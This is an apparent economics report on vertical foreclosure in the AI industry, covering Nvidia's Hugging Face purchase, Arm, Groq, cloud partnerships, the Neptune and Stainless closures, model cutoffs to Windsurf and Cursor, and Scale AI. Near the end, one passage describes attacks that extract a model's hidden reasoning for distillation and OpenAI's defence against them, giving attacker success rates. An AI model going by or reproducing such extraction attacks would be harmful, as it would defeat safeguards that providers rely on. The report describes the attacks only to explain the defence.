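In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models, and said it would keep the site open to competing chip makers. Google made a similar promise when it bought ITA's flight software. The Hugging Face purchase has not closed, so Nvidia's promise has not been tested. Other recent deals in chips and cloud computing are also hard to judge, because several companies have gained more power over their rivals' supplies or customers but there is little public evidence that they have used it.

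### What Nvidia is buying

In 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, which hosts open models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, and the data that developers use to train and test them. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, writes that the platform has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies. Hugging Face also writes free software that loads a model and runs it on a chosen chip, and it sells hosting to developers who don't want to run models themselves.

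Estrada (2026) calculated that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue. In 2025, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued the company at $7 billion, according to Outlook Business. Nvidia was already a small investor, along with Google and Salesforce.

Open models and chips are complements, so Nvidia sells more chips if open models spread. That gives it a reason to pay this much even if it never changes how the platform works or harms anyone. Fortune (2026) noted when the companies signed the deal that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are all developing chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. The smaller firms and universities that download open models cannot develop their own chips, and they usually run the models on Nvidia's processors.

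### How a chip maker could use the platform

AMD, Google, Amazon and Intel make AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. They do not sell them on Hugging Face, but they need developers there to find that models run well on their hardware. The platform is therefore part of their route to customers, and an owner that shut them out would be practising customer foreclosure. An outright ban would be obvious, but Nvidia could favour its own chips in less visible ways.

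It could start with the defaults on a model's page, which offers developers ready-made code and a list of companies that will host the model. If the code assumes an Nvidia chip and the first host listed uses Nvidia chips, many developers will accept both without comparing alternatives.

Software support could matter more. A new model usually needs some adjustment before it runs fast on a particular chip, and Hugging Face's engineers do part of this work with chip makers. If they finished the Nvidia version on the day a model came out and the AMD version three months later, AMD's chips would look slow during the months when developers cared most about that model. The Justice Department feared this kind of delay when Lam tried to buy KLA.

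The owner also controls how the site ranks and recommends models. Nvidia, which says it is already the largest contributor with more than 500 models, could give more prominence to those it has tuned for its own chips.

Even if Nvidia changed nothing at Hugging Face, it would see which models are gaining users and which datasets customers download, as Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out. A rival that brought an unreleased chip to Hugging Face's engineers for testing would have the same worry that Arm's licensees had when Nvidia tried to buy Arm.

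Vertical arithmetic gives little reassurance here. Hugging Face earns about $150 million a year, while Nvidia had sales of about $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of chip sales, it could make up for losing all of Hugging Face's revenue by selling $214 million more in chips, about 0.1 percent of its sales. The fear of losing users is a stronger restraint. Michael Monaghan, an investor quoted by Axios, argues that neutrality keeps developers on the platform, and if they left, Nvidia would lose the position it paid for. That risk should discourage any change that developers would resent, but it would do less to prevent a gradual drift in which Nvidia's chips always work a little better.

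Users could leave Hugging Face more easily than retailers could replace Kiva. Anyone can copy a model's files to another site, and Hugging Face's main software libraries are open source, so outsiders could maintain their own versions. In China, many developers already use ModelScope, a similar platform from Alibaba. Users' habits would be harder to change, because a lot of AI software downloads models from Hugging Face automatically and a competing site would have to persuade millions of people to look there first. AMD, Google and Amazon could afford such a site, though each might hesitate to build one that also helped the other two.

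### Four promises

Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) lists four commitments by Nvidia. The company made three in its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission: the platform will stay open, people can still upload and download the models they choose, and Hugging Face will keep supporting other chip makers. Huang added the fourth on social media and in his blog post, writing that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to build on Hugging Face.

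Inside the Suits proposes to check, a year after the deal closes, whether a model built for AMD's or Intel's chips still gets equal treatment. This is a good test, but Nvidia could fail it and still keep all four promises in its filing, by supporting AMD's chips adequately and its own chips excellently. Huang's blog post says that developers will choose the hardware they want, but a developer choosing freely between a polished product and a neglected one will probably choose the polished one.

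The fourth promise looked weaker within ten weeks. Huang resigned on 11 November, and Nvidia's finance chief took over while the board looked for a successor. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded by recommitting to open-source AI while Nvidia's strategy was unclear. The board then reinstated Huang, who returned on 1 December. Delangue has since said that the turmoil did not derail the plan, and Nvidia still expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). An authority should want such promises in an enforceable order, because the person who made them may leave.

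### Questions in Washington and Europe

Reuters reported on 28 October that the US Justice Department was asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition. Officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but did not report the questions. Deals of this size normally prompt questions, so the inquiry alone does not mean that the department will sue. The department would say only that it would keep prioritising the advancement of "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI, which may be a hint that it is reluctant to obstruct a leading American AI company.

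The department has also been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct for several years, covering its acquisitions, its stakes in other firms and whether it put pressure on buyers of its chips. In July, France's competition authority was close to finishing its own long investigation of the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

Bologa recounts that ten civil society organisations asked European competition authorities to investigate the Hugging Face deal. They argued that Nvidia could steer Europe's open-source developers towards its own products, and so replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips.

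Supporters of the deal argue nearly the opposite. Ossowski (2026), in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*, argues that open models let European companies and governments run AI on their own machines instead of renting it from OpenAI or Anthropic. An opinion article in Brussels Report concludes that the purchase suits Europe's interests, but only if Hugging Face stays neutral between chips, clouds and models. Both sides' arguments therefore depend on how Nvidia will behave. MLex, in *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, expects Nvidia's pledge to keep Hugging Face open to be the central issue in both the American and the European reviews.

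The European Commission may not be able to review the deal. Bologa writes that European regulators are already scrutinising the pledge, but Hugging Face is too small for an automatic review, so jurisdiction may depend largely on the General Court's coming ruling on Run:ai.

### Arm begins to compete with its customers

Arm gained a motive for foreclosure without buying another company. In March 2026 it announced its own data-centre processor, with Meta as the first major customer. Until then it had mainly licensed designs to others, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all build data-centre processors on its technology. The FTC's inquiry into Arm, which Bloomberg reported in May, concerns this new business.

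Arm earns more from a cloud company that buys its processor than from one that designs its own and pays Arm a royalty. This gives Arm the same incentive that the FTC saw in Nvidia's failed bid for the company. Arm could encourage cloud companies to buy its processors by raising royalties, releasing new designs to licensees late, or keeping the best designs for its own products. The Japanese investment company SoftBank owns about 90 percent of Arm and is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so it could gain if Arm served OpenAI better than it served OpenAI's competitors.

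No public evidence shows that Arm has done any of this to a data-centre customer, but it has threatened Qualcomm, which makes phone and laptop processors. In October 2024 Arm gave Qualcomm 60 days' notice that it would cancel the licence under which Qualcomm designs its own processors. The two companies disagreed over whether Qualcomm needed new terms after it bought the chip start-up Nuvia. A jury mostly sided with Qualcomm that December, and Arm withdrew the notice a few weeks later. Qualcomm later reportedly complained to competition authorities in the United States, Europe and South Korea. Because the dispute was about licence terms, it is weak evidence of a plan to shut out rivals. But if Arm can threaten one of its largest customers with a 60-day deadline, it has considerable leverage over smaller ones.

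Arm's licensees could switch to data-centre processors from Intel and AMD, which do not use Arm's technology, or design chips around RISC-V, a free set of basic processor instructions. But a cloud company that has spent years moving its software to Arm-based chips would need years to move it again. Its existing contracts, often long-term, protect it better than these alternatives do, at least for designs it has already licensed.

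### Nvidia and Groq

Groq, an American start-up, designed chips that run trained AI models quickly. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff, for a reported $20 billion. Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* describes the agreement as non-exclusive, and Groq kept its name and its cloud service.

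The terms of Nvidia's deal with Groq leave other companies free to license the same technology, but a licence is worth less in practice now that Groq's founder and other senior staff work for Nvidia. Still, Groq's technology has stayed on the market. Nvidia announced in a blog headline in August 2026 that the Groq 3 LPX was in full production. A buyer that only wanted to remove a competitor would have had no reason to bring that competitor's design to market within eight months.

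Other firms lost a possible alternative to Nvidia. Groq competed with Nvidia more than it supplied Nvidia's competitors, so the deal was closer to buying a rival than to buying a supplier and cutting off its customers. Companies that want very fast chips from someone else can still go to Cerebras, which signed a contract worth more than $10 billion with OpenAI in January 2026. But there are few independent chip designers, so losing one matters.

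Under American law, companies may have to report an exclusive patent licence in advance as an asset purchase, but they usually don't have to report a non-exclusive one. Stan reported in September 2026 that the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid a merger review. Three US senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, had already written to both competition agencies about such arrangements. The department could still challenge the deal as a merger, although Nvidia has already built a product with the technology and the staff.

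### Cloud companies and the developers they fund

In 2024 the researcher Tomás Aguirre mapped the ties among 25 leading AI companies, from makers of chip equipment to model developers, and found moderate vertical integration. The best-known ties were cloud companies' investments in developers. In January 2025 FTC staff published a study of three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic.

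The staff found that the cloud companies had received large financial stakes in the developers, some rights to be consulted and some exclusive terms. The developers also had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on computing that costs the investor $2 billion to provide. The investor has then paid a net $3 billion for a $4 billion stake. A competing cloud company must make an equally good offer to win the developer's business, and it cannot do so without spare cash to invest.

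FTC staff warned that the partnerships could leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, make it expensive for a developer to change clouds, and give the investors confidential information about a company they also compete with. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, dissented from part of the study.

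The exclusive terms between Microsoft and OpenAI loosened in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only cloud provider, but in January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead, and in October it gave up that right too. In return, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A week later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host the interface through which outside companies use OpenAI's models, but an amendment in April 2026 let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud.

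For several years, Amazon and Google could not offer their cloud customers OpenAI's best models, which is a case of withholding. Amazon responded in 2023 by investing in Anthropic, whose models it could sell instead. Amazon's cloud business kept growing, and the investment made Anthropic a stronger competitor to OpenAI. Amazon might have invested in Anthropic anyway, but this resembles what happened when Quiet Logistics lost its robots and paid for a replacement.

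Jonathan Barnett, a legal scholar, argued in 2026 that these partnerships are mostly non-exclusive and efficient. Deals since 2025 support the claim that they are mostly non-exclusive. OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and others. Anthropic, already funded by Amazon and Google, added Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in November 2025. The efficiency argument is also sound, though limited. A developer needs data centres that cost billions before it has the revenue to pay for them, and a cloud company will build them more readily if it shares in the developer's success. Carmakers and machine builders face the same hold-up problem on a smaller scale.

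Barnett's argument fits the strongest developers best. OpenAI could persuade Microsoft to give up its exclusive rights because every cloud company wanted OpenAI as a partner. A small developer that depends on one investor for both cash and computing lacks that leverage, and its contract may never become public. A non-exclusive contract also does not prevent an investor from learning what the developer is building.

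### Doing without Nvidia's chips

Nvidia is less able to foreclose competition if its customers can buy chips from someone else. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs, called TPUs, and rents them out through its cloud. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. Anthropic also uses large numbers of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs, and runs its models on Nvidia's chips as well. This shows that a frontier developer can work with three kinds of hardware.

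AMD sells to everyone and does not compete with AI developers. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to about 10 percent of AMD's shares for almost nothing if the orders and AMD's share price reached certain targets. Foreclosure theory predicts that large buyers who fear depending on one supplier will support another, and this deal is an example.

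Anthropic and OpenAI can pay engineers to rewrite their software for a new chip, but a start-up with ten programmers who have always used Nvidia's CUDA software probably can't. Hugging Face matters most to small firms like this because its libraries hide many of the differences between chips. If the libraries worked worse on AMD's hardware, these firms would have no easy way to make up for it. The share of sales that rivals lose after a cutoff (L in the earlier calculation) could therefore be low for the largest developers and high for small ones.

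Some of the substitutes also belong to competitors. Google and Amazon develop their own models, so an independent developer that moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's depends on a company with a stronger motive to hold it back. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of these chips. If Nvidia reserved more of TSMC's capacity than it needed, it could leave rival chip designers short without refusing anyone a chip, as the theory of raising rivals' costs describes. Nvidia buys a very large part of that capacity, but its own sales are enough to explain these purchases.

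China provides the closest test of how AI developers would manage without Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that, despite the American export ban on Nvidia's best chips, Chinese developers have released open models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, that rival leading American ones on benchmarks at much lower cost. The test is imperfect because these companies have also used weaker Nvidia chips that they could buy legally, older stock and computers abroad. Huawei and other Chinese firms now make alternatives, but they trail Nvidia in performance and cannot yet produce enough. The case suggests that restricting access to the best chips slows developers without stopping them, though it took a large country's money and engineers to keep going.

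Nvidia also has little reason to help one AI developer defeat the rest. It has invested in competing developers, including Anthropic. By selling to many developers, Nvidia can play them off against each other, while a single dominant developer could demand lower prices or replace Nvidia's chips with its own. Nvidia's interests would change if it owned a leading developer. According to Stan, Nvidia is discussing buying Reflection AI, which makes open models, or adding to its existing investment in the company. Reflection is far behind the leaders, so for now a takeover would give Nvidia only a weak motive to withhold chips from them.

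## AI tools and models withheld from competitors

Two smaller deals are easier to judge than Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face because the buyers have already acted. In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, whose software tracks the training of AI models, and in May 2026 Anthropic bought Stainless, whose software writes code libraries. Outside customers of Neptune and Stainless learned on the day each deal was announced that the service would close. Model developers have also cut off, or threatened to cut off, coding tools that a competitor was buying, but those disputes ended differently.

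### Neptune's training dashboard

Training a large model can take weeks, and researchers want to catch faults early. Neptune, founded in 2017, ran a hosted service that collected measurements from each training run, such as the model's error rate and the activity in each layer of the network, and displayed them as charts. Researchers used it to compare thousands of runs and find faults. If a run uses 10,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, a day of training costs $480,000, so finding a fault a day sooner saves that much.

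OpenAI (2025) announced on 3 December that it was buying Neptune, for a reported price of less than $400 million in shares. The two companies had already been building tools together, and OpenAI expected Neptune's software to help it move faster and learn more from each experiment. The announcement did not mention Neptune's other customers. Neptune's founder, Niedźwiedź (2025), wrote in *We are joining OpenAI* that the company would wind down its outside services within a few months.

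The hosted service shut in March 2026, so customers had about three months to export their records and move. The customers included Samsung, HP and Roche, none of which trains models that compete with OpenAI's. Roche, a drug company, had also been a client of Grohmann when Tesla ended that firm's work for other companies.

Weights & Biases and Comet already sold similar dashboards, and MLflow is open source, so no owner can withdraw it. To switch to one of these, a team has to change the code that sends out the measurements and convert its old records. Switching would have been hardest for a team halfway through a long run.

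Weights & Biases also changed owners in 2025, when CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents chips to OpenAI and other AI developers, bought it. CoreWeave kept selling the tool to everyone. It earns its money from AI developers and does not compete with them, so it had nothing to gain by withholding the tool from any of them.

### Stainless and its code libraries

A program that uses a company's online service has to send requests in exactly the right format and handle errors and delays. Most companies publish a library that does this, often called a software development kit or SDK. Stainless automatically generated these libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go, Java and other languages from a file in which the customer described every request its service accepted. When the service changed, the customer edited the file and got new libraries. Stainless also generated connectors that let AI agents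 use a service.

Anthropic (2026) announced its purchase of Stainless on 18 May. It said that hundreds of companies relied on Stainless, which had generated every official library for Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Google were also customers. In *Stainless is joining Anthropic*, the founder, Rattray (2026), estimated that about a quarter of the world's professional programmers had used a library or documentation site made with Stainless.

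Stainless began closing sooner after its announcement than Neptune had. From that day, it stopped accepting new customers, projects and libraries, and began winding down its hosted products. Rattray offered existing customers help with moving, and confirmed that they owned the libraries they had generated and could modify them. In its announcement, Anthropic left it to the founder to explain the closure, as OpenAI had with Neptune.

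OpenAI's libraries therefore worked as well after the purchase as before it, but OpenAI lost an automatic way to update them when it added features. Kiva's customers were similarly able to keep running their old robots but not to buy new ones. OpenAI's position was easier because any competent engineer can edit a library.

Other companies, such as Speakeasy and Fern, already sold competing generators, and programmers could use the free OpenAPI Generator. Coding agents, including OpenAI's own Codex, can also do much of this work. Even if OpenAI had to assign ten engineers to its libraries at $1 million a year each, that would cost $10 million a year, at most about 0.1% of its revenue. The loss would be harder for a small company with no engineers to spare, but few such companies compete with Anthropic.

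### What the buyers gained

Taking customers from rivals is a poor explanation for either closure. In the vertical arithmetic described earlier, withholding is profitable only if rivals lose a significant share of their sales, and ChatGPT users seem very unlikely to leave because OpenAI changed how it produced its libraries. The owners gave up little revenue by closing access, but they also had few sales to gain.

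The new owners' need for the engineers' time is a better explanation. Niedźwiedź wrote that his team would keep building tools for researchers at OpenAI, and Rattray wrote that his would work on connecting Claude, Anthropic's model, to other software. A hosted service needs people to answer customers, fix faults and guard against intrusions, which takes time away from the new owner's projects. Tesla also chose to have Grohmann's engineers work on its own projects instead of outside customers' before the Model 3. A buyer that wanted only the engineers could in principle sell the service to another company, but it would be hard to sell without the team that built it.

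The rivals might have left even if the services had stayed open. Neptune's records would have shown OpenAI how a competitor trained its models, and the files that Stainless processed could reveal a customer's unreleased features. Google would probably not have sent such files to Anthropic. By closing the services, the new owners mostly turned away customers such as Roche, which could have stayed without revealing anything to a competitor.

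Both buyers took a different approach with open-source tools, which they promised to keep open source. Anthropic bought Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, in the same week that OpenAI announced the Neptune deal, and OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Astral, which makes popular tools for Python programmers. They gave up little by promising this, because anyone may copy the code and keep developing it, so cutting rivals off would only have led to a competing version. However, the new owners employ most of the people who improve these tools, so they can decide which problems to solve first.

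The closures may do more harm by discouraging new tools than by removing existing ones. A company that has lost two suppliers will hesitate to rely on a start-up that an AI developer might buy. It may prefer open-source software or write its own. That protects the company but hurts independent toolmakers, whose best customers are often the same AI developers.

### Windsurf loses Claude

Coding tools such as Windsurf and Cursor depend on their model suppliers far more than OpenAI depended on Stainless. These tools send a programmer's request to a model and show the result in an editor, so they have little to sell without a good model.

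In June 2025, Anthropic stopped supplying Windsurf with three versions of Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Windsurf had less than a week's notice. Other companies that resold Claude could not supply enough to meet demand, so Windsurf removed these models from its free and trial plans. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch.

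Users could also keep using Claude in Windsurf by opening their own Anthropic account and entering its access key. This was the only way to use the newest version, Claude Sonnet 4, in Windsurf because Anthropic had not offered it to Windsurf directly. These users paid Anthropic for each request on top of any Windsurf subscription. Anthropic was therefore still selling Claude to Windsurf's users, but on terms that made Windsurf a worse deal.

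Anthropic had said it was reserving capacity for lasting partnerships, but Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay. A shortage could explain why Anthropic had to turn away a customer, but not why it chose Windsurf. The cutoff also saved capacity only to the extent that users used Claude less, because a request takes the same computing power whether Windsurf or the user pays for it. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the reports about OpenAI were the main reason for the cutoff.

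One interpretation is that Anthropic wanted to weaken a tool that competed with its own Claude Code, but later events count against the simplest version of this. OpenAI never completed the purchase, reportedly because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Three days after Google's July deal for Windsurf's leaders and technology, Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company, including the product, the brand and most of the employees. Cognition announced at the same time that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models.

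Anthropic resumed supplying Windsurf under Cognition's ownership even though Windsurf still competed with Claude Code, so its objection was evidently to OpenAI as the owner. Either of two motives would have led to the same conduct. Anthropic may have feared that OpenAI would study Claude's answers, or it may have wanted to deny OpenAI a popular coding tool that ran on the best available model.

The cutoff lasted about six weeks and, as far as outsiders can tell, did not stop Windsurf's growth. Cognition, which bought Windsurf, put Windsurf's annual revenue at $82 million and said its business revenue had doubled in three months. But these figures are a buyer's description of its own purchase, and revenue from companies on yearly contracts would not have dropped within six weeks.

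### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

A year later the same question arose with a larger tool, Cursor. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reported the agreement in June 2026, days after SpaceX went public. SpaceX paid in stock and closed the deal on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract to supply Cursor.

Under its contract with Cursor, OpenAI could cancel only within a limited period after a change of owner. It set the shutoff for 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed, which gave programmers about 11 weeks. Cursor kept its existing models until then, but OpenAI refused to supply new ones, including Astra, the powerful model it was about to release. Because models become outdated quickly, this refusal could have done more damage than the shutoff.

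OpenAI cited two incidents to justify its distrust of Elon Musk's companies. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the social network in 2022. In 2026, Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, the developer of Grok, had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs, which OpenAI's terms forbid. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI.

The Twitter incident was a supply cutoff after a takeover. OpenAI had been paying about $2 million a year for Twitter's data, and the New York Times reported in 2023 that Musk ended the arrangement because he thought the price was too low. OpenAI now threatened to do much the same to Musk. This history makes OpenAI's distrust easier to believe, but it also gave OpenAI a motive to retaliate.

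Constantin reports that after the shutoff, programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own access keys, at standard prices. This fits poorly with the fear that SpaceX would copy the models, because the requests and answers would still have passed through software that SpaceX owned. OpenAI would have had some protection, since it can limit and monitor each account, and thousands of small accounts are a clumsy way to collect training data. But a company that considered the risk of copying urgent would probably have closed this route too.

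### Would a cutoff have paid?

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of its user traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Cursor also offered models from Anthropic and Google, as well as the Grok model it had developed with SpaceX's AI unit. Truell had reason to understate the loss, and his figure predates Astra, which might have attracted more users.

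OpenAI could still have profited. Suppose that 100 Cursor users rely on OpenAI's models. After the shutoff, 20 keep using them with their own API keys, 40 switch to another model inside Cursor and 40 leave Cursor, of whom 24 subscribe to OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI loses its profit on 80 users and gains 24 subscribers, so it profits overall if each subscriber brings in more than about 3.3 times the profit of a Cursor user. That is possible, because a subscriber pays OpenAI directly and may buy other services from it.

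Cursor, however, would have lost only 40 of every 2,000 users, or 2 percent, if traffic is a fair guide to the number of users. A cutoff can therefore benefit the company that withholds the model without doing much harm to the competitor. Constantin argued in August that the move hurt Cursor less than it would have in June, because by then Cursor belonged to a company with a leading AI laboratory.

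Anthropic was the most likely beneficiary. *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, by Shah and Kalia, reported that within hours of OpenAI's notice, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said it would add computing power to support Claude in Cursor. Anthropic competes with SpaceX in models and with Cursor in coding tools, just as it competed with OpenAI and Windsurf in 2025, but this time it expanded supply. It had a partnership with SpaceX, may have had more capacity than a year earlier, and stood to win over the programmers OpenAI was about to stop serving. When one supplier withdraws, another often has a reason to step in, which limits what the first can achieve.

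Kaplan said in 2025 that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic sells Claude through a tool owned by the maker of Grok, which is about as odd, so it does not follow a general rule against supplying competitors. It seems to decide case by case, as OpenAI does.

Programmers had little legal protection. EU rules have let customers of cloud services change provider on two months' notice since September 2025, and from January 2027 the old provider may not charge them for the move. Constantin noted that nobody has yet ruled on whether access to a model counts as a cloud service. Even if it does, the rules would not have helped, because they don't protect customers whose provider stops serving them.

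### The December agreement

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, reports that the agreement strengthens protections governing how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Grok Build gained access to all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. Neither company disclosed the price.

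OpenAI also credited technical progress by the two teams but did not describe it. 송 (2026), in *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회*, connects the progress to new defences against distillation. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes distillation as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI calls distillation adversarial when someone does it to another company's model without permission.

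OpenAI gives a safety reason for stopping adversarial distillation, as well as the obvious commercial one. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, OpenAI argues that a copied model could acquire dangerous abilities, such as hacking, without the original's safeguards. It had a particular reason to worry about Astra. On 7 August it disclosed that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on its own scale of hacking ability.

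The main new defence protects a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it works through before it answers. OpenAI now ties this hidden text to the conversation that produced it, so an outsider cannot feed it into another conversation and get a model to reveal it. OpenAI also stopped older models with weaker safeguards from reading the text. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered the reasoning 54.0 percent of the time with Astra's original safeguards and 0.2 percent with the new ones in GPT-6.2 Astra.

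OpenAI withheld the model until it had a defence and then sold it, as one would expect if its safety concern was sincere. 송 also reports that OpenAI halted internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, so it bore some of the burden itself. However, the defence does not hide a model's final answers, including all the code it writes for a programmer, from the tool that displays them. A competitor can train on those answers, and only the contract prevents SpaceX from doing so.

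A different reading doesn't assume bad faith. OpenAI had a short period in which it could cancel, after which it would have been bound by a contract it had signed with a small independent company. Giving notice let it negotiate a new one. The companies were already talking in August, when Truell said he hoped to resolve the issue, and OpenAI's extension in November suggests that it preferred a deal to a shutoff. Under this reading, the result is close to what theory predicts when an owner can threaten to stop supply, which is that sales continue on terms that favour the supplier more. Since the price is secret, outsiders can't tell how much the terms changed.

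SpaceX has so far kept other developers' models in Grok Build, although its ownership would have let it remove them, and has publicly committed to offering a variety of models from other companies. Programmers can switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX with a single command. Many chose the tool for that freedom, so restricting it to Grok would have driven away customers SpaceX had just paid $60 billion to reach. However, Grok 4.7 is the tool's flagship model, and SpaceX can still favour it through default settings and prices.

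### A clause that every developer can use

OpenAI pointed out that its ban on training competing models resembles xAI's terms. Anthropic's terms contain a similar ban. Each of these companies buys or tests the others' models, so each can usually find grounds to accuse a competitor of a breach.

In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. It said that, shortly before the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code in ways its terms prohibited. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for safety tests and performance comparisons.

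OpenAI was using Claude partly to improve its own work, so losing access could have slowed that work a little, but it still had models of about the same quality. The clause would be more dangerous if one coding model were clearly better than the rest, because its owner could deny every rival a tool that speeds up research and cite a legitimate contract term each time. A customer challenging this would have to rely on the refusal-to-deal rules, which seldom help.

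Outsiders have trouble judging such accusations because only the provider making them can see the customer's requests, and it has commercial reasons to interpret them harshly. Musk's admission under oath is unusual because it is public, but it concerned xAI before SpaceX bought it. OpenAI offered no evidence that Cursor had broken its terms during nearly four years as a customer.

### Customers who left Scale AI

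In the cases so far, the supplier made the decision, but with Scale AI the customers did. Scale hires large numbers of contractors to write, label and grade the examples AI models learn from. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Scale promised to remain independent and to keep customers' data away from Meta.

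Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with it in 2025, but Reuters reported within days that Google intended to leave. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, although it said it had started winding it down months earlier. In July Scale laid off about 14 percent of its staff.

Meta had not cut anyone off from Scale. Its competitors left because the orders an AI developer places with Scale reveal its plans. If Google asks for thousands of graded answers to legal questions, anyone who sees the order knows what Google wants its next model to do well, and the grading instructions show what it considers a good answer. Boehm and Sonntag call this kind of departure self-foreclosure, and Western Digital's purchase of Komag may have had the same effect on other disk drive makers.

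Scale's customers could switch to other suppliers. Surge AI was already at least as large as Scale by revenue, and Turing, Labelbox and Mercor offered similar services. Labelbox's chief executive told Reuters that he expected customers leaving Scale to bring his company hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October, five times its value in February. Contractors often worked for several of these firms, so much of Scale's workforce was available to its competitors.

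If Meta's investment in Scale was meant to deprive rivals of training data, it would have failed. Meta's own researchers reportedly used Surge and Mercor too. The investment makes more sense as an expensive way to hire Wang and some of his colleagues, with Meta willing to accept the loss of Scale's customers as a side effect. A competition authority that looked only at the customers Scale lost would have had trouble telling whether Meta wanted to hire staff or to harm rivals.

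### How the cases compare

| Input and supplier | Who lost it | Notice | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training dashboard, Neptune | Samsung, Roche, HP and others | About 3 months | Weights & Biases, Comet, MLflow | Closed to outsiders in March 2026 |
| Library generator, Stainless | Hundreds of companies, including OpenAI and Google | None for new projects | Libraries already generated, other generators, coding agents | Hosted products wound down from May 2026 |
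| Claude models, Anthropic | Windsurf | Less than a week | Gemini, users' own Claude accounts | Access restored after about 6 weeks, under a different buyer |
| GPT models, OpenAI | Cursor (threatened) | About 11 weeks, then extended | Claude, Gemini, Grok | New agreement in December 2026 |
| Training data, Scale AI | Nobody; Google and OpenAI left | Not applicable | Surge, Mercor, Turing, Labelbox | Scale lost major customers and kept selling |

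Substitutes were available before the cutoff in every row of the table, whereas Kiva's American customers waited about four years for one. Most AI tools run on ordinary computers, and a competitor can sell a copy to a new customer within minutes. Companies trying to replace Kiva had to design a robot, build it and persuade warehouse operators to trust it.

The length of notice mattered more for Windsurf than for Cursor. Windsurf had days to find another source of a model that many of its users preferred, while Cursor had 11 weeks and a parent company with its own model. If Anthropic had given Windsurf the same notice, the cutoff would have taken effect after the OpenAI deal collapsed.

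Neither closed tool reopened, but both coding tools regained access to the models they had lost. Restoring access to a model takes only a contract and some computing power, so OpenAI could do it quickly. Reopening Neptune would be harder because its engineers have spent months fitting their software to OpenAI's systems. A model supplier can therefore threaten to withhold access repeatedly, and its customers can hope to negotiate, whereas customers of a toolmaker that is shutting down are given a closing date.

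## Could withholding entrench a single AI developer?

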